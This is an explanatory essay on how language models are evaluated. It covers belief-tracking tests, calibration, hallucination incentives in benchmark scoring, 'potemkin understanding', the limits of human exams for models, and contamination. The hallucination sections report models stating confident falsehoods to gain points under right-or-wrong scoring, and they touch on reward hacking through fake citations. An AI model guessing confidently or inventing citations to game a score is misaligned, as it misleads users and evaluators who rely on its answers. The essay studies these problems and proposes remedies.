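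That difference might be because some prompts both invite fact-checking and are harder to answer. So Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to check the facts, and accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% on average across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. Most of the failures therefore came from answering whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. This mistake is easy to make because people seldom say "I believe the Earth is flat. Do I believe that?", and a listener might well take it as an invitation to correct them. The remaining errors and the sensitivity to wording still matter. The five largest models usually did well when the user was 80% confident of a false claim, but their accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points when the user was 100% confident.

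These results mainly measure whether a model can keep track of who believes what, which a therapist or a lawyer using one would need it to do. They provide little evidence about whether the model knows the facts in question, because knowing a fact doesn't require a concept of knowledge. A toddler can know where the biscuits are without having one.

### Reliability and confidence

Reliability depends on how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets 1. Spelling out works for almost any word, so R1's answer much more plausibly counts as knowledge than a lucky 1 from V3 would.

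A model can still be useful where it is unreliable if it can identify which of its answers to trust. Kadavath and colleagues gave an early, optimistic assessment in the title of their 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Kalai and colleagues cite it as evidence that both a model's replies about its certainty and its internal activity help predict whether its answers are right.

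We can reasonably expect a model trained only to predict text to be well calibrated. If it gives 90% probability to continuations that turn out right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, so training pushes it to do so. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

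But a model can be well calibrated without knowing much. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model started with 9% accuracy and an average gap of 51 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. When the researchers rewarded calibration alone, the gap shrank to half a point, but accuracy fell to zero. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. With another reward formula, accuracy rose to 20% and the gap fell to 16 points, so training can improve both.

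### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, try to explain why models state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. The first part of their argument concerns models that have only learned to predict text. Such a model has to spread its probability over possible answers, and it can avoid errors only if it can tell valid answers from invalid ones. Their bound on its error rate is

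*err* ≥ 2 × *m* − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and wrong answers, and *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is. The term *m* is how often the model misclassifies answers in a test where half are valid and half are wrong answers chosen at random. The model counts as accepting an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/|*E*|.

Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the true one. It misclassifies half of the test, so *m* is 0.5. There are two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If *δ* is zero, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the model's error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%. More generally, if 20% of the birthdays in the training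 text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained on that text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. The second part of the argument is that most benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model that is right with probability *p* averages *p* points by answering and 0 by declining, so guessing improves its expected score even when *p* is tiny. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine, Humanity's Last Exam among them, give no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same for four older benchmarks, including MMLU.

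The published version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions, and what the scores would be with a penalty of one or three points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
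|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told always to answer | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 | −208.3 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini in the ordinary test, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini always to answer, it scored slightly higher than o4-mini had (last row), which shows that o4-mini's lead came from guessing.

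### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip.)

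Exams have long penalized wrong answers. The new part is telling the model what the penalty is. In the 2026 version, the researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple method for reducing hallucination in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about the headline score would drop it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 18 to 30 out of 100. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than declining every question.

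Some benchmarks now subtract points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) now gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67, on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores on the public and private questions are almost the same, so the rise probably doesn't come mainly from models having seen the public ones.

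The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest are questions it declined or answered partially. Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark in late 2025 but had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In an April 2026 snapshot, Artificial Analysis put the lowest rate of any model at 17%. The lowest is now 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4.

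The model that knows the most answers is not the best at recognizing when it doesn't know one. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its net score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer. When it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. It presumably knows far fewer of the answers but usually declines when it doesn't know. A single net score doesn't show this difference, so testers should also report accuracy and wrong answers separately.

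### Objections to the remedy

The 2026 version acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold. A model might learn to account for the stated penalty in tests and still guess when unsure in ordinary conversation. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that new scoring rules affect which models look best, but change training only where developers also train on the benchmark. It's also unclear how much of the problem comes from the reward for guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues blame both this reward and missing knowledge, but do not test their effects separately.

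In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a language model only continues text and has no internal representation of what it knows, so no reward can teach it when to decline. In their view, any "I don't know" would be just another learned phrase. They conclude that only an external system that checks claims against a store of facts can eliminate hallucination.

The results for GPT-5-mini are strong evidence against this. If it declined without regard to what it knew, declining would remove the same proportion of its right answers as of its wrong ones. When told always to answer, it was right on 22% of the questions it attempted. When free to decline, it was right on 43% of them, because declining removed wrong answers on about 56% of all the questions and right answers on only about 6%. Something in the model therefore distinguishes, imperfectly, between questions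 it can answer and questions it can't. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a penalty doesn't give a model the facts it lacks, but a model doesn't need those facts to decline.

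## Why an exam that works for people may not work for a model

An examiner asks a student a few dozen questions and concludes from the answers that the student could handle thousands of others. This usually works because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, and a good exam includes questions that catch them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same exam is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand things the way people do. It sets out the argument formally, then tries to measure how often models pass such a test without understanding the concept being tested.

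### Keystones and potemkins

Take the haiku, which Mancoridis and colleagues define as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to the concept, such as possible poems and possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f*: *X* → {0, 1},

which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Only one interpretation, *f*<sup>∗</sup>, is correct. The set *F*<sub>h</sub> contains every interpretation that a person might have, and *F*<sub>l</sub> contains every interpretation that a language model might have. Someone who thinks the middle line needs eight syllables has an interpretation that belongs to *F*<sub>h</sub> but differs from *f*<sup>∗</sup>, and all the haikus they write will be wrong in the same way.

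Nobody can check a student's verdict on every possible poem, so an examiner needs a small set of strings that settles the matter. Mancoridis and colleagues call it a keystone. It is a minimal set *S* with this property:

if *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*<sup>∗</sup>(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*<sup>∗</sup>.

Nobody who misunderstands the concept can answer every question in a keystone correctly. Suppose everyone holds one of three views of the haiku: that it has 5-7-5 syllables, that it has 5-8-5, or that any three-line poem will do. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then a keystone by itself, because only a person with the correct rule will say no.

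Suppose a model accepts 5-7-5 poems as haiku unless they mention a train. No person misunderstands haiku this way, so no examiner would test for it. The model rejects the 5-8-5 poem and passes, but it is wrong about every haiku that mentions a train. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Each string the model gets wrong is a potemkin.

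If *F*<sub>l</sub> = *F*<sub>h</sub>, any keystone for people is also a keystone for models. This condition is stricter than necessary. The exam would still work if models had very strange misunderstandings, as long as each one led to at least one wrong answer on the keystone.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when they asked about the result, it seemed to recognize this. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

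They accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source, but they dispute the inference that it can also do the other things a person with that score could do.

### Defining a concept and using it

In their first procedure, Mancoridis and colleagues looked for concepts that a model could define but not use. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers judged 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2%) correct. They treated a correct definition as the keystone because we trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus.

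The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether an example was genuine, for instance whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions. For a literary technique, it might have to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In editing, they changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

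For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the overall error rates were 27.5% in classification, 40% in generation and 40% in editing. The paper gives the first of these as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no tasks:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

The paper doubles the error rate for classification, so a model that guesses at random and gets half the questions wrong has a rate of 1. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, half of its guesses will be wrong, so doubling its error rate gives the share of questions it did not know. But the paper prints this doubled rate next to undoubled rates for generation and editing. This makes classification look like the models' worst task, although they made the fewest errors on it.

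The results also vary widely between subjects. Averaged over the seven models, the raw error rate on game theory was about 21% in classification but 71% in generation. For psychological biases, it was about 35% in classification and 16% in generation. If the errors came mainly from the models misunderstanding the concepts, the subjects should rank in roughly the same order on both tasks.

The details of the tasks offer another explanation. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse) and no repeated numbers. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still get the other requirements wrong. To test whether models could classify biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The answer counted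 as correct was the majority view of three psychologists, who could reasonably disagree about whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism". Each model also wrote only one example per concept, so a single model's generation rate in game theory is based on at most nine answers.

### Models grading themselves

The second procedure needs no human graders. The researchers gave a model a question from MMLU, the older benchmark of exam questions. If the model answered correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers in separate queries, and the researchers counted every unexpected grade as a potemkin.

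Across nine models the rate was 0.62, again a doubled figure, so 31% of the grades were unexpected. When a model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either when answering, if the answer was wrong, or when grading, if the answer was correct. Mancoridis and colleagues describe the rate as a lower bound, because the procedure misses wrong answers that the model accepts.

A related test measures "incoherence". Each model wrote five genuine and five false examples of each of the 32 concepts, and later had to identify which were genuine. The table shows the overall results on both scales.

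| Test | Models | Published rate | Wrong or inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 7 | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating examples | 7 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 7 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Grading its own answers | 9 | 0.62 | 31% |
| Incoherence | 9 | 0.22 | 11% |

The self-grading rate is a lower bound on errors of some kind, but not on misunderstandings. The researchers told the grader to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so a model could reject a right answer over a clumsy step in the explanation. It could also miss a planted error, since the researchers had asked for subtle ones. The keystone was a single multiple-choice question, which a person with no understanding could sometimes guess.

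An example in the paper shows how hard the errors are to interpret. Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins, which is right because they share great-great-grandparents. Claude then did not agree with its own answer. The error could come from a confused idea of cousinhood or from a slip in counting generations, which many people who understand cousins also make.

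### Would people do better?

According to the plain-language summary of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, models fail tasks that "any human with true conceptual understanding would handle easily". Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the tasks to check this. They present selected failures that they think a person who understood the concept would not make.

People make mistakes even on questions designed to be easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, researchers had four people answer each of 315 candidate prompts using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 80.3% of the answers were right. The researchers kept the prompts that at least three of the four people had solved, and on those 90.8% of the answers were right. They attributed all the remaining misses to human error, not ambiguous wording. So people can understand questions perfectly well and still get about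 9% of them wrong. The models' error rates of 27.5% and 40% are much higher, but without human results on the same tasks we can't tell how much of the difference comes from harder tasks.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes the missing comparison, though it guesses that people's error rate would probably be below 20–30%. The post undoes the doubling to make the figures easier to read, but it also halves the generation and editing rates, which were never doubled, so its figure of 20% for each of those tasks should be 40%.

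The post makes a more serious objection, that students can and do memorize definitions without understanding them. Physics teachers have studied this for decades.

### The Force Concept Inventory

The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test of about 30 questions on force and motion that requires almost no calculation. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, based its wrong answers on 28 common misconceptions. One question asks about a collision between a heavy truck and a small car. By Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other, but many students answer that the truck exerts more.

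Physics professors tended to find the questions trivial until they saw how their own students did. In regular physics classes at Arizona high schools, the average score rose from 27% before the course to only 48% after it. A regular class at Harvard averaged 77% after the course, slightly below the 80% that Hestenes and colleagues treat as the threshold for thinking in Newton's terms. Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, had read about such results and assumed his students would do better. He says the results shocked him when he gave them an earlier version of the test. During that test, one student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or how they actually thought about these things.

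Hestenes and colleagues also interviewed 16 graduate students about buoyancy and found that only two really understood it. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force comes from a difference in pressure. When a model can state a rule without understanding it, as these students could, Mancoridis and colleagues count it as a potemkin.

The graduate students show that stating a principle is not a keystone for buoyancy, since by definition a confused person can't pass a keystone. This weakens the first procedure, which treats definitions as keystones, but doesn't refute the formal argument. How much it weakens the procedure depends on the concept. A student could easily memorize the definition of a mixed strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players randomize their moves and none gains by changing, without being able to construct one. It's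 harder to imagine someone who can state the 5-7-5 rule and count syllables but can't recognize a haiku.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated larger keystones by requiring a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions. The larger keystones helped only modestly. But if a model has to get all ten right, a model that is right 95% of the time and errs at random would pass only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

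The Force Concept Inventory might be a better keystone for people, meaning a set of questions that shows whether someone understands a concept. Hestenes and colleagues warn against relying much on any one question, because students without the concept sometimes choose the right option and students with it sometimes choose a wrong one. In their view, only someone who thinks in Newton's terms will choose Newton's answers consistently across the whole test. The test works by offering students the mistakes they are likely to make, which supports the idea that human misunderstandings are few and structured.

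*Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, tested soon after its release, scored 60%. Several of its errors matched a common belief among beginners that an object immediately moves in the direction of a push, regardless of how it was moving before. In *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) rewrote 23 of the questions as text so that a model could answer them without diagrams. He found that the same version of ChatGPT performed similarly and that GPT-4 came close to the level of an expert physicist.

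So models do make some human mistakes, but the test could hardly have revealed any other kind, because nearly all its wrong options are human mistakes. A model with a misconception no student has ever had would still have to choose one of the printed answers, and it might well choose the right one. GPT-4's high score suggests that it had few of the usual misconceptions, but the score doesn't show whether it had unusual ones.

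There is some evidence that abilities depend on one another differently in models than in people. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) gave models that accept both images and text a main task about physical scenes, and separately tested the perception and physical knowledge that the task seems to require. When a model passed all five component tests, it did only slightly better on the main task than when it failed some, or even did worse. Most correct answers came when a model had passed only three or four of the components. If models needed all five abilities, passing every test should have gone with much better results on the main task. An examiner who assumed that models need the same abilities as people to solve it would have credited these models with abilities they had failed to show in the component tests.

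### Misunderstanding or noise?

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from the incoherence test that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. If so, the formal framework does not quite fit models, because an interpretation *f* assigns each string one verdict, while an incoherent model's verdict on the same string changes from one time to another. The framework also doesn't fit Mazur's student, who had one set of answers for class and another for real life.

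The conclusion also depends heavily on two models. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, but the other seven averaged 0.11, and none scored above 0.19. The two lowest scores came from reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.04. Working through an answer before giving it may remove much of the inconsistency, although OpenAI's o1-mini, another reasoning model, scored 0.16.

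These models were consistent but still made many errors. DeepSeek-R1 almost always judged its own examples consistently, but it misclassified about 24% of the researchers' examples and failed 52% of the editing tasks. It also did poorly at grading its own answers, with a rate of 0.50, worse than the 0.38 of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. This may be because a better reasoner plants errors that are harder to catch. The published rates can't confirm this because they combine planted errors with the model's ordinary answers.

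The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), co-written by one of the original researchers. It ran 12 tests of self-consistency on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts. In each test, a model produced something with a stated property and then judged whether its output had that property. Agreement was 0.89 for genuine examples and 0.67 for false ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting these scores from 1, to match the scale of the 2025 incoherence test, gives 0.11 and 0.33. Their average is 0.22, the same as the overall figure for the older models.

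The match may be a coincidence, since the concepts, prompts and most of the models had changed. GPT-4o, which had the worst incoherence score in 2025, reached almost perfect agreement on several of the similar tests in 2026. A score that changes this much with the prompts and concepts reflects the test as much as the model. The follow-up also did not repeat the comparison between defining a concept and using it, and it tested models older than the current leaders. We therefore don't know whether the 40% error rates would hold for a model such as Claude Fable 5.2.

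Mancoridis and Hitzig checked how much of the disagreement was random by running 200 tests five times each. On average, 92.3% of a test's runs gave the majority verdict. Random variation of that size could explain most of the disagreement about genuine examples, where models rejected only about 5.5% of what they had written. It can't explain the worst result. When models had to give a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then recognize that the reasoning was incomplete, they did no better than chance on average. This isn't necessarily a failure to understand, because a model might have written complete reasoning despite the instruction and then judged it correctly.

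Other disagreements come from vague questions. Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, but later denied that all three attributes applied. People might also be inconsistent about whether the line is "frequently observed".

A model's agreement with its own answer can be just as misleading. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked models to reason about worlds with different laws, such as one in which force equals mass times velocity. In 22 of 30 trials where a model made an error, it failed to detect it. The sample is small, but a self-grading test would have counted many of those errors as successes, so Mancoridis and colleagues are right that self-grading can underestimate errors.

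The follow-up found a similar problem in medicine. More self-consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes in a set that doctors had validated, even after adjusting for the models' scores on medical exam questions. The comparison covers only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The pattern across models may arise because some tend to approve whatever they read, which would raise their consistency and leave their mistakes uncorrected. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

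*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) defines understanding by how well a system's stated probabilities avoid committing it to a set of bets that it is certain to lose. Checking every possible set of bets is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. Any person or machine with limited resources can therefore be consistent only on questions up to some level of complexity. On this view, a single contradiction doesn't show that a system lacks understanding, and what matters is how simple a question has to be before the contradictions stop.

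### The wider case against human tests

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without relying on potemkins. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model a psychological test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and score their questions using data from a particular group of people, and a score may lose its meaning outside that group, even for other people. For example, nobody would use the SAT, an American college admission test, to assess young children.

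Their main technical requirement is measurement invariance. If *X* is the score on a question, *ξ* is the trait that the test is meant to measure and *g* is a group, then

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*),

where *F* is the distribution of scores. Two test takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A question that involves counting letters would probably violate this for people and language models, since tokens make letters hard to count even for a model that is good at arithmetic.

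To check for invariance, researchers can fit the same statistical model to answers from people and from language models. In a simple version, the score on question *i* is

*X*<sub>i</sub> = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *λ*<sub>i</sub>*ξ* + *ε*<sub>i</sub>,

where *α*<sub>i</sub> is a baseline, *ε*<sub>i</sub> is noise and *λ*<sub>i</sub> shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If the values of *λ*<sub>i</sub> differ between the groups, the question does not measure the same thing in both.

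A model can get a total similar to a person's on a personality test without responding to the content of the statements. Many of these tests ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and score some in reverse, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. Average human scores in one sample were between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model would look like a typical person.

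The case is weaker for academic exams. A personality test has no right answers, so if its scores don't measure personality in a model, we learn very little from them. A model that solves a hard physics problem has at least solved it, whatever trait the exam was designed to measure. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can be useful for ranking models, though they think the rankings are reliable only for models trained on the same data. But they reject treating a score as evidence of a human trait. They warn that a model's success on the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that AI had invented.

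Fauss (2025), a researcher at the testing organization ETS, argues in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* that an exam that works for people may not work for a model. Part of the case for the SAT is that its scores predict how students do at college, but this doesn't apply to language models because they don't go to college. People who design tests for humans also assume that test-takers have some basic skills. In a test of critical thinking, for example, they will probably assume that everyone can count and knows the points of the compass, but they can't safely assume this about language models.

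It is possible to get the missing evidence, however. For example, a law firm could check whether models with higher bar exam scores make fewer errors in its own research. Fauss describes companies that already build tests around the tasks they want a model to do and the mistakes that earlier models made. A company using such a test doesn't have to assume that the model resembles a person, only that new tasks will resemble the old ones.

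In linguistics, the dispute depends on the difference between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argue that traditional linguistic tests use performance as evidence of human competence. In their view, the same answers from a model do not show the same competence, because models do not acquire language the way people do. They compare models and people to airplanes and birds, which both fly but by very different means. They don't object to tests that measure only how well a model uses language.

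The analogy also shows the limits of their argument. Airplanes do fly, and an altimeter would give a bird's height as well as a plane's. If having an ability means getting a result, it doesn't matter that the mechanism is different. But it would be a mistake to infer from a plane's flight that it can also land on a branch. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, call this kind of mistake an unlicensed generalization. A task that indicates certain underlying capabilities in people may not indicate them in a model. They also criticize researchers who attribute human-like abilities to models without comparing them to humans. The same criticism applies to researchers who call a model's failures non-human without testing people.

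The distinction between competence and performance can also work in a model's favour. When a tired student who understands haikus miscounts a syllable, we treat the mistake as a lapse in performance. The potemkin rate, however, counts every wrong answer as a misunderstanding. To treat models and people alike, testers would have to check whether an error recurs when the task is simpler or the model has more time.

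*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects to tests that check whether models have learned strict rules of grammar and meaning, because people's generalizations about language are not strict rules. If that is right, failing such a test doesn't show that a model differs from people. The objection also matters for potemkins, because Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules with one correct interpretation. That works well for Pareto optimality, which has an exact definition, but less well for slant rhyme, where competent readers can disagree about how similar the sounds must be.

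Sühr and colleagues point out that even for a test designed for models, nobody has settled what population to calibrate it on. Thousands of models are available, but many are variants of a few originals, and developers keep releasing new ones with different weaknesses. A set of questions that caught every misunderstanding in one generation of models might miss some in the next. But unlike examiners testing students, researchers can control what a model learns before the test and ask it the same question thousands of times, changing one detail at a time.

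## What happens to scores when the questions are changed

Suppose a model gives the correct total for 10 notebooks at $11 each. A tester then changes the price to $12, or the notebooks to folders, and asks again. A model that can multiply will get the new questions right too, but one that has only stored the original answer will fail when the price changes. Testers can therefore learn something about how a model got its score by changing the questions, without looking inside the model.

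The tester can change something that should not matter, such as a name, and check whether the model still answers correctly. They can also make a small change that reverses the right answer and check whether the model's answer changes with it. Either way, the new question should be no harder than the old one. If the price becomes $11.37 and the number of notebooks becomes 17, a wrong answer may only be a multiplication error.

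### How contamination and shortcuts raise a score

Benchmark questions can enter a model's training data when a developer collects the files in which researchers published the benchmark, or web pages that discuss its questions. Some developers may also add the questions on purpose to raise the score. Removing exact copies may still leave translations and rewordings in the data.

The size of the effect depends on how many answers the model has stored. If it has stored the answers to a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right, its score is

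*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

A model that would otherwise answer 70% of the questions correctly scores 73% if it has memorized the answers to a tenth of them. If it has memorized all the answers, it can score 100% whatever its ability.

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) describes less direct kinds of contamination. A model can learn the typical form of a benchmark's questions without seeing the ones in the test. Developers can also compare versions of a model on a benchmark and keep the one that scores best, which fits the model to the test even if none of the questions enter the training data.

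A shortcut can raise a model's score even on new questions. Fodor describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on logic problems generated by a program. BERT got nearly all the test problems right when they came from the same program. When the researchers generated the same kind of problems with a slightly different program, its accuracy fell, almost to chance on the harder ones. BERT had learned patterns that the first program had introduced by accident. For example, if problems with many rules have the answer "true" more often, a model can do well by counting rules.

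A private set of questions, like the one kept for Humanity's Last Exam, can reveal contamination but may miss shortcuts. If the same people wrote the private questions in the same way as the public ones, the same shortcuts will work on both. To find shortcuts, testers need out-of-distribution questions, which come from a different source or are of a different kind.

### An attempt to measure contamination

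Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU. They first searched the web for 513 of its questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this rule, 13.8% were contaminated. Developers who collect web pages could easily have picked up these questions, but the search can't show that any particular model trained on them.

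Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points. They calculated this by multiplying a typical accuracy of 74% by the 13.8% and by a fixed factor of 0.4, and did not compare accuracy on contaminated and clean questions. According to the formula above, this many stored answers could add at most about 4 points to a score of 74%.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite each of 100 questions in two ways, once by rewording it and once by describing its main person or thing instead of naming it. Six models answered all the versions. Their average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Qwen3-235B, the best of the six, fell from 83.3% on the originals to 68.8% on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o stayed at about 59%.

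These figures are rough. The average drop on the indirect versions is 11.5 points in the breakdown by subject but 7.0 points in the breakdown by model. Both cover the same answers, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. The paper also doesn't describe anyone checking that GPT-4o kept each question's meaning. The indirect versions are also harder, because the model first has to work out what the description refers to.

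In the last experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong option or a word in the question and asked the models to supply it. They report signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions. Most of these signs come from the hidden words, which five of the models supplied correctly between 50% and 62% of the time. But language models learn to predict missing words, and they can often do so in sentences they have never seen. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the models' results with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, but they needed to compare them with the same models' results on new questions.

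DeepSeek-R1 supplied none of the 513 hidden words exactly and got only 29% of the original four-option questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to a special kind of memory that stores ideas without their wording. A more likely explanation is that their software failed to find the answers in R1's long outputs.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 edition, which suggests that it was easier, but models did worse. A possible explanation is that the 2024 questions were in the models' training data. Each edition has only 30 questions, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

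### Fodor's case against benchmark scores

Fodor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, argued in February 2025 that benchmark scores are not a reliable sign of general ability. He thinks they have lost much of their value as measurements because developers now aim for high scores. He adds that few benchmark designers have shown that higher-scoring models do better at real tasks.

Fodor also collects evidence that models fail when questions change. In one set of tests, reordering multiple-choice options changed accuracy by up to 25 points. In another, ChatGPT changed 20% to 40% of its answers when researchers reworded the questions. GPT-4's accuracy on a logic problem fell from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and reordered the premises. Fodor concludes that models rely on complicated surface patterns and often fail to learn the structure of a problem.

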